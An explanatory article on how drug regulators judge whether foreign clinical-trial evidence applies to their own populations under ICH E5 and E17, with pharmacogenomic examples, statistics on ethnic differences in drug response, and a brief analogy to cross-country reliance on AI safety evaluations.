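# Bridging studies and multiregional trials: when safety evidence from one country counts in another, for drugs and for AI

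## Why regulators ask whether foreign evidence applies at home

To sell a medicine, a company must convince each country's drug regulator that the medicine works and is acceptably safe. Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials, which companies rarely run in every country where they hope to sell. A regulator in Tokyo or Beijing may therefore receive an application based largely on trials of patients in Europe or North America, and must decide how far the results apply to patients at home. Governments face a similar question about artificial intelligence when officials in one country have tested a model that people in many others use.

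Two international guidelines deal with this question for drugs. Both come from ICH, a council in which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules for testing medicines. *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), or E5, sets out how a regulator can judge foreign trial results and when it should ask for a small local "bridging" study instead of a full repeat. *General Principles for Planning and Design of Multi-Regional Clinical Trials* (2017), or E17, covers the planning of a single trial that runs in several regions at once.

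### What a trial measures

A randomised controlled trial assigns patients by chance either to receive a new drug or to join a control group, which receives a placebo (an inert copy) or an existing treatment. The groups should then be similar in everything except the treatment, so a difference in outcome too large for chance to explain readily suggests that the drug caused it. The outcome measured, such as blood pressure after twelve weeks or survival after five years, is the trial's endpoint.

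A small local study can confirm a drug's main effect and still miss its rarer harms. Safety (the harms a drug causes) usually takes more patients to study than efficacy (the benefit it produces in a trial), because every patient in a blood-pressure trial contributes a reading, whereas a rare reaction shows up only in the few who suffer it. In E5, ICH puts the number of patients for assessing serious adverse events "in the 1% range" at about 300. If each patient runs a 1% risk, the chance that at least one of 300 suffers the event is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, compared with 26% among 30 patients.

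A drug's dose leads to an outcome through two processes. Pharmacokinetics is how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and eliminates the drug. Researchers usually study this by drawing blood at intervals and measuring the drug's concentration. Pharmacodynamics is the drug's effect on the body, such as blocking an enzyme, lowering cholesterol or relieving pain.

Dose-response is the relation between the amount of a drug and the size of its effect. When the dose-response curve is steep, a small change in dose makes a large change in effect. Suppose one tablet produces a blood concentration 30% higher in one population than in another. If the curve is flat, hardly anyone would notice, but if it is steep, the extra 30% could turn a good dose into a harmful one.

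Regulators cannot tell from blood samples alone whether a foreign result applies at home. Differences in pharmacokinetics (how the body handles a drug) come mainly from patients' bodies, and ICH regards them as easy to identify. Differences in pharmacodynamics (how the drug affects the body) can also come from patients' surroundings, such as the other medicines local doctors prescribe, and ICH warns that these differences may be hard to find without a clinical study in the country concerned.

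### ICH and its guidelines

ICH stands for the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use. According to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021), regulators and research-based drug companies from the United States, the European Union and Japan started it in April 1990. Its stated purposes include preventing unnecessary duplication of clinical trials. At the time of E5, ICH had six sponsors, one regulatory body and one industry association from each region. The American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), named them when it published E5 in the United States as *Guidance on Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998).

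In 2015 ICH became a non-profit association under Swiss law and opened membership to other regulators and industry groups. It grew from 8 members and 2 observers that year to 25 members and 43 observers by June 2026, according to *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026), a notice from the Swiss regulator Swissmedic. Hong Kong became the twentieth regulatory member in November 2026, as its government announced in *HK joins int'l drug standards body* (2026).

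An ICH guideline passes through five steps. First, experts in a working group agree on a technical text. Second, all members, including industry, seek consensus on it, and the regulators release it as a draft. Third, the regulators consult in their own countries and the working group deals with the comments. Fourth, the regulatory members adopt the final version, and fifth, each of them puts it into effect at home. Companies help to write the guidelines and stand to save money from fewer repeated trials, but ICH explains that only regulators vote on adoption.

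### Why regulators had foreign trials repeated

Before 1998, regulators often asked companies to repeat all or much of their foreign research locally. One reason, according to ICH, was concern that "ethnic differences" might change a drug's safety, efficacy or right dose in the "new region", ICH's term for the place where a company seeks approval. "Ethnic" here covers genes and body weight, but also diet, medical practice and how doctors run trials.

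Japan, the prominent case, required trials in Japanese subjects until the E5 guideline appeared, according to *Analysis and enhancement of risk management for ethnic differences in antineoplastic drugs*. A company with a drug from abroad had to repeat its dose-finding and pharmacokinetic studies in Japan and add a comparative trial. Japanese officials pointed to possible genetic differences in how patients handle drugs, while American companies saw a barrier to trade. US regulations, by contrast, have provided for the use of non-US data since 1985, according to *Can the accepting foreign clinical data policy improve innovation investment*. Japan put E5 into effect with a notification of 11 August 1998, and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Basic principles on Global Clinical Trials* (2007) traces the country's acceptance of bridging to that notification.

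Suspicion about regulators' motives persists. Skerritt, Chan and Chakravarty (2026), in *Advancing Wider Implementation of Multi-regional Clinical Trials in East Asia*, note that a demand for local trials can also be a way to attract clinical research to a country. A regulator may have both a sound biological reason and an industrial one, and an outsider cannot easily tell which mattered more. This is a reason to make regulators explain their demands for each drug, which they don't have to do under a blanket rule.

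In E5, ICH warns that extensive duplication of trials can delay new treatments and that it wastes resources companies could spend on developing other drugs. How serious these problems are depends on how often regulators would learn something new from the repeated trial. In 1998, ICH thought that many medicines behave comparably across regions.

Skerritt and colleagues cite an analysis of drugs that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2019, in which 10% showed differences in exposure (the amount of drug reaching the blood) or response that researchers could link to race, ethnicity or genetic factors, compared with 21% of drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Based on these figures, a rule requiring every study to be repeated locally would have found a difference for a minority of drugs and delayed the rest unnecessarily.

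The review's listed affiliations include Eli Lilly, a drug maker that has an interest in fewer local trials. Trials that enrol few people from a population are also unlikely to reveal a difference in it, so the true share may be higher. But many of the differences that researchers do find are too small to matter. Skerritt and colleagues argue that even a 20–40% difference in blood levels would rarely require a new dose, except for drugs whose helpful and harmful doses are close together.

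Although the old rules are gone, several East Asian economies still have a significant "drug lag", in which companies submit new drugs for review later than in the United States or the European Union, or never submit them. Skerritt and colleagues attribute the lag partly to incomplete adoption of E17. They add that even a bridging study, though far smaller than a full repeat, can delay an application.

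Accepting foreign results too readily is also risky, because patients may get the wrong dose. ICH gives the example of angiotensin-converting enzyme inhibitors, a common class of blood-pressure drugs, which lower blood pressure less in Black patients. A regulator that copied a dose from trials in white patients could leave many Black patients undertreated.

Patients at home may also suffer a harm that the foreign trial had almost no chance of detecting. Carbamazepine, a drug for epilepsy, can cause severe skin reactions (Stevens-Johnson syndrome and toxic epidermal necrolysis), and in Han Chinese patients the risk is strongly associated with a gene variant called *HLA-B\*1502*. Skerritt and colleagues report that 10–15% of people from southern China, Taiwan and some other parts of Asia carry the variant, compared with at most 0.1% of white people. A trial with 300 patients from southern China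 would include about 30 to 45 carriers, while a trial with 300 white patients would most likely include none, however well designed it was. Skerritt and colleagues also stress that such cases are well known because they are rare.

Local data may not protect patients if prescribing doctors don't see them. *Analysis and enhancement of risk management for ethnic differences in antineoplastic drugs* describes two cancer drugs, cabazitaxel and abemaciclib, whose Japanese review reports showed a high rate of serious adverse reactions in Japanese patients. The regulator had this evidence, but the labels gave doctors only the foreign or overall rates. Patients had serious reactions soon after the drugs went on sale, and the labels were later revised.

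### Data, inspections and verdicts

A country's regulator can rely on another's work in several ways that are easy to confuse. It can accept foreign trial data, which its own experts then review. It can accept a foreign inspector's report on a factory or trial site instead of sending its own inspectors. It can also accept another regulator's approval in place of all or part of its own assessment.

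A regulator can accept another country's data, inspections or verdicts, and each requires a different kind of trust. If it accepts data, it can check the analysis and reach its own conclusion. If it accepts an inspection, it relies on the competence of inspectors it did not train or send. If it accepts a verdict, it also accepts a judgement about how much risk is worth how much benefit, and two countries with the same facts may weigh them differently.

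Members of the European Free Trade Association founded a convention in 1970 on recognising each other's inspections of drug factories, but cooperation on inspections remains patchy. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes a report from the European Medicines Agency in *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort*. According to its account, regulators willingly share their plans for inspecting makers of active ingredients but have made only moderate progress in sharing the inspection reports. Joint inspections fell by half from one reporting period to the next.

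Regulators commonly use the word "reliance" for accepting another regulator's verdict. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reported in a newsletter that the British government has promised to bring an "International Reliance Framework" to Parliament by autumn 2026.

E5 and E17 concern only data. Under E5, the new region keeps its own requirements, and the guideline covers when foreign results may satisfy them. When the FDA published the text, it added that the guidance did not bind the agency. Under E17, a company can send the results of one trial to many regulators at once, and each still decides for itself. Hong Kong's government followed the same pattern in *HK joins int'l drug standards body*, announcing its membership of ICH along with a new centre that would let the city evaluate and approve drugs independently.

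Regulators in different countries can reach different decisions even when their patients are similar. Studies have found few differences in how Japanese and Korean patients process medicines. Yet Skerritt and colleagues report that over 40% of small-molecule drugs (conventional, chemically made medicines) approved between 2012 and 2020 had different dosing regimens in the two countries. Biology probably explains only part of that gap. Regulators' habits and local medical custom are likely reasons for the rest, but we can't tell from this figure alone how much each contributes.

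### The same question for AI

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. The testers pick one version of a model, the trained program that produces the answers, and set the conditions it runs under, including its instructions, the software tools it may use and any filters that block dangerous requests. They give it a set of tasks, score the responses by a rule, and report the result. They might test a capability by having the model look for exploitable flaws in software, or test safety by sending it several hundred requests for help with a crime and counting how often it refuses.

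Some of the logic of drug trials applies directly to AI. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of requests, and each request is an independent draw, testers have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer in 300 requests and a 26% chance in 30. The distinction between data, inspections and verdicts also applies. A government could use another government's test scores in its own review, rely on foreign officials' examination of the developer's security, or accept their conclusion that the model was safe enough to release.

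Other parts of the comparison are less certain. Patients' bodies differ, whereas a developer can run an identical copy of a model in every country, which is a reason to expect test results to apply across countries. But people elsewhere may write to the model in another language, and a company may offer it there with different filters. An evaluation in English with one set of filters doesn't test those conditions. If competent testers in one country have found a model acceptably safe, a second country still has to work out what it can conclude from that finding about the model's safety for its own people, and how much testing of its own would fill the gap.

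## Why a drug's effect can change from one population to another

A trial measures a drug's average effect in the patients who took part. Statisticians call anything that changes the size of a treatment's effect an effect modifier. The average carries over to another country if the effect modifiers don't differ between the two groups of patients, or if the differences cancel out. To use a foreign result, a regulator has to work out which modifiers matter for the drug and how common they are among patients at home.

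### Intrinsic and extrinsic factors

ICH E5 divides the factors that may change a drug's effect into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. Intrinsic factors are characteristics of the patient, such as gene variants, age, sex, height, weight, body composition and poor organ function. Extrinsic factors come from the patient's surroundings. They include diet, smoking, drinking, pollution, sunshine, income, medical practice and how closely patients follow their prescriptions.

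ICH also counts the design and conduct of clinical trials as an extrinsic factor, which it calls "particularly important" for a regulator relying on studies from another region. Differences in how trials are run can make the same drug appear to act differently. Suppose two hospitals give the same pill to similar patients, but one tests their blood every week and the other every month. The first will probably record more abnormal results. The choice of endpoint can have a similar effect. Skerritt and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 late-stage Alzheimer's trials that concluded that subtle differences between endpoints in Japan and the United States had a significant effect.

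Medical practice can change a drug's effect. A new blood-pressure drug, for example, may do less for patients who already take two others. Medical practice can also change the measured benefit, because a trial compares the drug with whatever the control patients receive. If doctors in one country give those patients a better existing treatment, the new drug's advantage will be smaller there, even though it works as well as it does elsewhere.

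Skerritt and colleagues argue that diet, smoking, drinking and income vary mainly between individuals, so a patient's country doesn't predict them well. Medical practice, comparison drugs and trial methods can differ more consistently between countries. Companies can reduce some of these differences by using the same comparison drug, endpoint and entry criteria everywhere.

### Carrying a result over to new patients

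Suppose a drug's effect depends on only one factor, z, and that people with the same z respond alike in both countries. The average effect in the new population is then a weighted sum:

effect in the new population = Σ over z of (effect at z) × (share of the new population with z)

A hypothetical drug that the liver has to activate improves a symptom score by 10 points in normal metabolisers, whose liver enzyme works, and by 2 points in poor metabolisers, whose enzyme doesn't. If 20% of people in the foreign country are poor metabolisers, the average benefit there is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points. If half the people in the new region are poor metabolisers, the average there is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.0 points. The drug has the same effect on each type of person in both places, so the new region's regulator can calculate the lower average without a new efficacy trial if it has the foreign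 results broken down by metaboliser type and a survey of the enzyme's gene in the new region.

In *External Validity* (2014), Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when this kind of calculation is valid, a property they call transportability. The researcher first draws a diagram of what causes what and marks every variable that differs between the two populations. The formula holds if, among treated people with the same z, knowing which population a person belongs to doesn't help predict the outcome. The diagram is based on the researcher's knowledge of the subject, so the method makes the assumptions explicit but can't confirm them.

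The formula fails if it leaves out a modifier. Suppose everyone in the new region takes a local medicine that halves the drug's benefit. The formula would still predict an average benefit of 6.0 points, but the true average would be 3.0. The foreign trial couldn't reveal this error if none of its patients took the local medicine.

It also fails for values of z that nobody studied. If the foreign trial had excluded poor metabolisers, researchers would have no estimate for half of the new patients. They can sometimes fill such a gap with a model, for example by extending results from 60- and 70-year-olds to 80-year-olds, but this relies on an assumption about biology.

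Even when the calculation is valid, its estimate can be less precise than the original trial's. Suppose 500 patients took part in the foreign trial, half of each metaboliser type received a placebo, and individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance, is 2 points for the 400 normal metabolisers and 4 points for the 100 poor ones. The standard error is 1.8 points for the foreign average and 2.2 for the new region's, because the new region's average gives more weight to the poor metabolisers, who were fewer in the trial.

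Whether a drug's effect differs between countries can also depend on whether researchers express it in relative or absolute terms. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks, it lowers the risk from 20% to 15% in one country and from 8% to 6% in another where heart attacks are less common. The relative effect is the same, but the drug prevents five heart attacks per 100 patients in the first country and two in the second. A regulator weighing that benefit against a side effect could reasonably approve the drug in the first country and not in the second.

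### Four drugs and their modifiers

Clopidogrel, which doctors prescribe to prevent heart attacks and strokes, resembles the invented drug. It is inactive until liver enzymes convert it, and the enzyme CYP2C19 carries out much of the conversion. People with two non-working copies of the *CYP2C19* gene produce less of the active form and so get weaker protection against clots.

The most common non-working variant, *CYP2C19\*2*, makes up 8–20% of gene copies in white populations and 29–50% in East Asian ones, according to one source in a table by Skerritt and colleagues. Another source in the table gives overlapping ranges of 8–27% and 6–49%. *The necessary conduct* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports 30.5% for Koreans, 27.7% for Chinese people and 23.3% for Japanese people.

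These are shares of gene copies, and each person has two copies. If 30% of copies are non-working and copies pair at random, 9% of people (0.3²) have two non-working copies and another 42% have one. At 15%, the figures are about 2% and 26%. Other non-working variants raise these totals, especially in East Asia, but most people in either population still have at least one working copy.

CYP2C19 activates clopidogrel but clears omeprazole, a stomach-acid drug, from the body. A poor metaboliser therefore has too little active clopidogrel but extra omeprazole. So the fact that CYP2C19 processes a drug does not mean that East Asian patients generally need more of it.

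A carbamazepine trial can miss a value of z if too few participants carry *HLA-B\*1502*, the variant behind the drug's skin reactions. The variant is common in Taiwan, but Skerritt and colleagues put it below 1% in Japan and Korea. A trial of 300 Japanese patients would include fewer than three carriers on average, so Taiwan's regulator would learn almost as little about this danger from a Japanese trial as from a European one. By contrast, a related variant, *HLA-B\*5701*, is more common overall in white people. It raises the risk of a dangerous reaction to the HIV drug abacavir, and experts recommend a genetic test before treatment.

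No such test exists for ACE inhibitors, the blood-pressure drugs that ICH uses as its example in E5. These drugs block production of a hormone that narrows blood vessels. On average, they have a weaker effect in Black patients. The usual explanation is that this hormone system tends to be less active in Black people with high blood pressure, so the drugs have less to block, though activity varies widely within each group. ICH cites the case to show that the whole relation between dose and response can shift in a new population.

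Gefitinib is a lung-cancer pill that blocks EGFR, a protein that signals cells to grow. In an international trial called ISEL, it did not significantly lengthen survival overall, but patients of Asian origin and people who had never smoked appeared to live longer on it. A later trial, IPASS, compared gefitinib with chemotherapy in East Asian patients. Gefitinib delayed cancer growth for longer than chemotherapy in patients whose tumours had a mutation in the *EGFR* gene, but chemotherapy did better in those without it. Since all the patients were East Asian, ancestry couldn't explain this difference. The mutation is more common in the tumours of East Asian patients and of people who never smoked, which explains why both groups appeared to benefit in ISEL.

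Doctors can test a tumour for the mutation, but they have no comparable way to predict gefitinib's most feared harm, interstitial lung disease, which inflames and scars the lungs. *Analysis and enhancement of risk management for ethnic differences in antineoplastic drugs*, written mainly by staff of the Japanese regulator, notes that the disease has been more common in patients on gefitinib in Japan than elsewhere. Japan added a warning to the label about three months after the drug went on sale. Researchers now use the mutation instead of ancestry to predict who will benefit from gefitinib, but being Japanese is still a warning sign for harm.

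### How often populations differ

The two figures that Skerritt and colleagues cite come from reviews led by Anuradha Ramamoorthy, a scientist at the FDA. *Racial/ethnic differences in drug disposition and response* (Ramamoorthy, Pacanowski and colleagues, 2015) found differences in exposure or response for 21% of new drugs approved in the United States in 2008–2013, but only a few of these differences led to separate prescribing advice for a population. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Drug Disposition and Response* (Ramamoorthy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found them for 10% of new drugs approved in 2014–2019.

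These shares don't measure how many drugs need a different dose, because the reviews also counted gene variants whose frequency differs between populations. Ramamoorthy later presented the combined results for 428 drugs in *Clinical Pharmacology Considerations for Evaluating Race, Ethnicity, Geography, and Ancestry* (2023), a set of slides that counts even a change of just over 20% in blood levels as a difference. A change of that size would rarely matter to a patient, if Skerritt and colleagues are right.

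Ethnic differences are less common in narrower counts. Skerritt and colleagues cite a study of the labels of 620 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2023. Only 6.5% of the labels reported an ethnic difference in pharmacokinetics, 1.6% reported one in safety, and 0.6% reported one in efficacy. In *Inter-ethnic differences in pharmacokinetics*, Olafuyi, Parekh and colleagues (2021) compared 237 studies and found no significant difference in 163 of them. Skerritt and colleagues suspect that the true share with no difference is higher, because journals are less likely to publish a study that doesn't find one.

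All these counts depend on who took part in the trials. Bernstein (2025), in *FDA drug trials exclude a widening slice of Americans*, reports that only 6% of trials behind new American drugs matched the country's racial and ethnic makeup. The figure comes from *Longitudinal clinical trial enrollment trends across 341 US FDA-approved drugs*, a study by researchers at two University of California campuses. In the invented trial of 500 patients, a group that made up 5% of patients would have 25 members, and the standard error for the drug's effect in that group would be 8 points. That error is as large as the gap between normal and poor metabolisers, so researchers could easily miss a big difference.

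Bernstein also reports that trials increasingly underrepresent Black and Hispanic people. Some of the fall from 21% to 10% could therefore reflect weaker detection. Skerritt and colleagues suggest a biological cause, the growing number of new drugs that are biologics, which are large molecules, such as antibodies, produced by living cells. The body doesn't process antibodies through CYP2C19 and related enzymes, so variants in those enzymes make little difference, and the dose-response curve is often flat. Both explanations could be partly right, and the percentages alone aren't enough to separate them.

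The evidence on side effects is less reassuring. *Analysis and enhancement of risk management for ethnic differences in antineoplastic drugs* covers 44 cancer drugs that Japan approved between 2010 and 2020. For 32 of them, at least one of four kinds of side effect was more common in Japanese patients, by at least 10 percentage points for most kinds and at least 5 for interstitial lung disease. Pharmacokinetics explained little of this. Japanese reviewers had compared blood levels for 25 of the 32 drugs and found no difference for 20. Body size doesn't seem to fully explain the gap either, since 8 of the 10 drugs with the same dose adjustment for body size everywhere still showed one.

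Chance probably produced some of these gaps, because many of the Japanese groups were tiny. For the thyroid-cancer drug vandetanib, the gap in lung disease is based on one case among 14 Japanese patients, compared with two among 231 others. If a side effect affects 30% of patients everywhere, and a trial includes 20 Japanese patients and a very large number of others, the Japanese rate will be at least 10 points higher 23% of the time by chance. If reviewers check three such independent side effects, they will find at least one gap of that size 54% of the time. The study also looked only for cases in which Japanese patients fared worse, so it doesn't show how often the opposite happened.

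Chance can't explain the largest gaps. In trials of cabazitaxel, 24 of 44 Japanese patients developed febrile neutropenia, a fever with a dangerous shortage of white blood cells, compared with 28 of 371 patients abroad. The Japanese patients were in a small early trial and the others in a large late one, so differences in how the trials were run may have contributed. But the danger was real, and in the three months after the drug went on sale in Japan, doctors reported 28 severe cases, five of them fatal.

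Approved doses are a poorer guide to biology. Jeon and colleagues compared 287 drugs on the approval lists of both Korea and Japan from 2012 to 2020 and found different dosing regimens for 104 (36%). Doses differed for over 40% of small-molecule drugs but just over 10% of monoclonal antibodies. Of the 287 entries on the Japanese list, 140 were changes to an existing approval, and doses differed for 63 of these (45%), compared with 41 of the 147 new approvals (28%). A regulator deciding about a new drug should give more weight to the 28%.

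Jeon and colleagues suggest that differences in legislation, not in patients, may explain some of the mismatches. Among the drugs whose doses differed between Korea and Japan, Taiwan had the Korean dose for 18 and the Japanese dose for 4, which would be strange if biology were the cause. Skerritt and colleagues cite a review of 62 drugs, mostly for blood pressure and cholesterol, in which Japan often approved the lower dose. The review concluded that Japanese reviewers may focus more on avoiding side effects and American reviewers more on efficacy.

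A drug can have the same approved dose in different populations and still affect them differently. *Impact of race on dose selection of molecular-targeted agents* covers 17 targeted cancer drugs, which act on particular molecules in tumour cells, and reports that each had the same final approved dose in Asia, North America and Europe. It concludes that separate early trials in white and Asian patients may be unnecessary. But the study by the Japanese regulator's staff included 22 tyrosine kinase inhibitors, a major type of targeted drug, and for 11 of them liver damage was at least 10 percentage points more common in Japanese patients. Companies may be right not to repeat their dose-finding trials, but they would still need to look for local side effects.

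Many of the people producing this evidence have a stake in it. The review by Skerritt and colleagues and several of the other studies have authors from drug companies. The two reviews behind the 21% and 10% figures had a lead author at a regulator. Jeon and colleagues list only university and hospital affiliations, but they use their findings to argue for a network of Asian trial researchers. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but they are a reason to trust the counts more than Skerritt and colleagues' conclusion that demands for local patients are rarely justifiable on scientific grounds.

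### Race and nationality as stand-ins

Regulators rarely know every modifier, so they often use race or nationality instead. Ramamoorthy's slides, which give her own views and not the FDA's, describe race and ethnicity as self-reported categories and "social-political constructs". The American category "Asian" covers people with origins in the Far East, Southeast Asia and the Indian subcontinent. Drug labels still use such categories. Her examples include a different dose of the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin for Asian patients and of tacrolimus, which prevents organ rejection, for Black patients. Other labels use a measurement. The dose of eliglustat, for example, depends on how well a patient's CYP2D6 enzyme works.

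Carbamazepine shows that race can be a poor basis for deciding treatment. If doctors withheld the drug from everyone of Asian descent, they would deny it to the 85–90% of patients from southern China and the more than 99% of Japanese patients who don't carry the risky variant, and they would still give it to the occasional white carrier. Doctors can avoid both errors by testing patients for the variant.

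A racial category can also mislead a regulator that extrapolates from a trial. Suppose half of the Asian participants in the trial of the invented drug are poor metabolisers, so their average benefit is 6.0 points. In an Asian country where only 20% of people are poor metabolisers, a regulator relying on the "Asian" result would expect a benefit of 6.0 points, but patients would gain an average of 8.4. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a similar problem, in which researchers use language proficiency as a stand-in for age. If two cities differ in language skills but not in age, adjusting the result for language skills makes it less accurate.

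Yu, Lin and colleagues (2021), who all work for Pfizer, argue in *Assessment of the Utility of Physiologically-based Pharmacokinetic Model for prediction of Pharmacokinetics* that doctors should adjust doses for enzyme variants, not for race. They point out that an apparent effect of race on blood levels may disappear once researchers account for the enzyme genes. They also tested whether a computer model of the body, checked against Western data, could predict blood levels of Pfizer compounds in Asian volunteers. The average error was below 1.25-fold for 8 of 10 compounds in Chinese volunteers and 7 of 12 in Japanese volunteers.

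This result is useful, but the test was easy. The compounds all behaved similarly in Asian and Western volunteers, at least after allowing for enzyme variants, so the test couldn't show how well the model predicts a large difference. When Yu and colleagues checked the predicted size of the difference between Japanese and Western volunteers, the predictions were close enough for only half of the compounds.

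Skerritt and colleagues also prefer to tailor treatment to individuals. Doctors can start with a low dose and raise it, measure the drug in a patient's blood, or order a genetic test. But tests cost money, are hard to fit into a clinic's routine, and don't help when nobody knows what to test for.

The best reason to keep recording race and nationality is that some of the factors that change a drug's effect are still unknown. *Surveys/Research Exploring Japanese Phase I Studies in Global Drug Development*, an industry study, examined 74 drugs launched in Japan between 2009 and 2019. Five had a pharmacokinetic difference, with total exposure in Japanese or other Asian volunteers 1.4 to 1.9 times that in the comparison group. For four of the five, body weight and the known enzymes and transporters (proteins that move drugs in and out of cells) couldn't fully explain the difference. A company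 that had measured only those factors would have predicted the wrong exposure. The data on some of the other 69 drugs were too limited to judge, so five may be an undercount.

The reason for a difference in benefit can be just as unclear. Finerenone, a drug for kidney disease in people with diabetes, has appeared to work better in Asian patients. *Finerenone in Asian patients with diabetic kidney disease* concludes that differences in exposure are unlikely to explain this fully, but adds that nobody has run an adequate study designed to compare exposure. The apparent advantage may come from an unknown factor that changes the drug's effect, or there may be no advantage.

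Even a known gene may not fully replace the population label. Variants in genes such as *CYP2C9* and *VKORC1* partly explain why people need different doses of warfarin-type blood thinners. *Addressing genetic diversity and health inequities* attributes African Americans' need for higher doses than Asian patients largely to these genes. But it mentions that the variants differ between populations in the size of their effects as well as in their frequency. If the same variant has a larger effect in one population than in another, the transfer formula fails, because people with the same z respond differently in the two populations.

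Nationality is also a clue to extrinsic factors, such as which other medicines local doctors prescribe and how often they check a patient's blood. A genetic test doesn't measure these. To separate genetic from extrinsic causes, researchers have to compare people who share an ancestry but live in different places. If Japanese patients in Japan and patients of Japanese descent in the United States both respond differently from other Americans, genes are a likely cause. If only the patients in Japan do, local practice or habits are more likely.

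The ICH guideline E5 relies on broad racial groups. It calls for comparisons of pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamics among Asian, Black and white people, and it accepts a study population as representative of the new region if it includes the region's major racial groups. A company may therefore study volunteers of the right ancestry outside the new region, but these volunteers see foreign doctors and may eat a foreign diet.

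## How ICH E5 decides whether a local study is needed

A regulator could object to an application based on foreign trials for two different reasons. The trials may fall short of the country's own standards, or they may meet those standards but describe patients who respond differently from patients at home. In E5, ICH keeps these objections apart. It sets out the assessment as a flow chart with four questions:

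1. Does the clinical data package meet the new region's regulatory requirements?
2. Is it appropriate to extrapolate the foreign data to the new region's population?
3. If the package falls short of the requirements, which further studies would meet them?
4. If extrapolation is in doubt, which studies would bridge the gap?

If the package meets the requirements and the regulator is willing to extrapolate, the company doesn't have to run any further clinical studies.

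### Completeness and extrapolation

ICH calls a clinical data package "complete" if it meets all the new region's requirements, wherever the studies took place. The package must describe the drug's pharmacokinetics, pharmacodynamics, dose-response, efficacy and safety in the foreign population. The main trials must follow good clinical practice, the international standard for running trials, and use control treatments, endpoints and disease definitions that the new region's regulator accepts.

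A complete package must also contain data on blood levels of the drug in a population relevant to the new region and, where possible, data on how the drug's effect on the body changes with dose. The company can collect these data abroad from volunteers of the relevant ancestry. A company that avoids a bridging study may therefore still have to test the drug in people who resemble the new region's patients.

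Suppose a foreign trial compared a new antidepressant with a placebo, but the new region's regulator accepts only comparisons with an existing antidepressant. According to ICH's *E5 Implementation Working Group Questions & Answers (R1)* (2006), E5 doesn't apply when the regulator rejects the control group or the endpoint, even if the drug is likely to work the same way in both populations. A bridging study can't help, because it extends a foreign result to new patients, and here the regulator has no acceptable result to extend.

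A data package can also be complete but still not support extrapolation to the new region. For example, an excellent foreign trial may have included hardly anyone with a gene variant that is common there. More trials of the same kind in the same population would add evidence but wouldn't resolve doubt about whether the results apply in the new region.

The two problems also differ in where a company can solve them. To complete a package, a company can run the missing studies in any region. ICH's examples are trials in patients with poor kidney or liver function, comparisons with another treatment at the new region's approved dose, and drug interaction studies. A bridging study, by definition, takes place in the new region. A company with both problems can sometimes solve them with one local trial.

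The boundary between completeness and extrapolation isn't always clear. A regulator can treat a difference in medical practice as a problem of extrapolation, because E5 counts practice as an ethnic factor. It can also find the package incomplete, because ICH advises that the package itself may be unacceptable if practice and the perceived need for a drug clearly differ. In that case, the data don't concern a disease that the new region considers pertinent. The choice matters to the company, which can expect to run one bridging study if the regulator doubts only the extrapolation, while E5 sets no limit on what the regulator may demand if it finds the package incomplete.

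### Which drugs are sensitive to ethnic factors

ICH calls a drug ethnically sensitive if its properties suggest that ethnic factors could change its safety, efficacy or dose-response enough to matter clinically. An appendix to E5 lists ten properties that make a drug more likely to be sensitive and nine that make it less likely. Most concern how much a small difference between patients changes the drug's level in the blood, or how much a change in that level changes the drug's effect.

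A drug that the body removes through a single pathway is more sensitive than one it removes through several. When a patient takes a drug regularly, its average blood level is inversely proportional to clearance, a measure of how efficiently the body removes it. If one enzyme accounts for all of the clearance, a patient with half the usual enzyme activity has twice the usual blood level. If the enzyme accounts for only a quarter of clearance, total clearance falls by an eighth and the level rises by 14%. The risk is greater if variants of the enzyme's gene are more common in one population than in another, as with CYP2C19.

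Prodrugs, such as clopidogrel, are inactive until enzymes in the body convert them. They are on the list because these enzymes control how much of the active form a patient gets.

Some drugs have non-linear pharmacokinetics, meaning that the blood level doesn't rise in proportion to the dose. This often happens when an enzyme is working close to its limit. In the standard equation for such an enzyme, the steady blood level is proportional to:

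dose rate ÷ (maximum removal rate − dose rate)

Suppose the dose rate is 80% of the usual maximum removal rate. The blood level is then 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 4 units. In a patient whose maximum is 10% lower, the same dose rate gives 0.8 ÷ (0.9 − 0.8) = 8 units, twice as high. With linear pharmacokinetics, 10% less clearance would raise the level by only 11%.

If a drug's dose-response curve is steep, differences in blood level cause large differences in effect. If its therapeutic dose range is narrow, those differences can more easily make a dose act like one outside the range. ICH defines this range as the gap between the lowest effective dose and the highest dose that gives further benefit. For example, a drug might begin to work at 10 mg and give no further benefit above 12 mg. In a population whose blood levels run 30% lower, 12 mg would act like 8.4 mg and might do nothing. If the range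 ran from 10 to 100 mg, 50 mg would work in both populations.

Low bioavailability also makes a drug sensitive. Bioavailability is the share of a dose that reaches the bloodstream. If something in the local diet adds five percentage points to that share, patients absorb 50% more of a drug with 10% bioavailability, but only about 6% more of one with 90%. Drugs that act without entering the general circulation are less sensitive, because differences in how the body processes them matter less.

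Two of the properties depend on what doctors and patients do, so a company can't learn them from the molecule alone. A drug is more sensitive if patients are likely to take it with many other medicines, or if people are likely to use it inappropriately, as they may with painkillers and tranquillisers.

ICH gives the properties no weights and warns that none of them predicts sensitivity by itself. A single pathway may not matter if the dose-response curve is so flat that doubling the blood level changes little. If regulators have approved other drugs in the same class at doses similar to those used abroad, they also have some reason to expect the new drug to behave similarly.

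### From no study to a controlled trial

ICH describes two situations in which a company may not need a bridging study. In the first, the drug is insensitive to ethnic factors, and medical practice and the way trials are run are broadly similar in the two regions. In the second, the drug is sensitive to ethnic factors, but the two populations are ethnically similar and doctors have enough experience with related drugs to know that the class behaves similarly in both regions.

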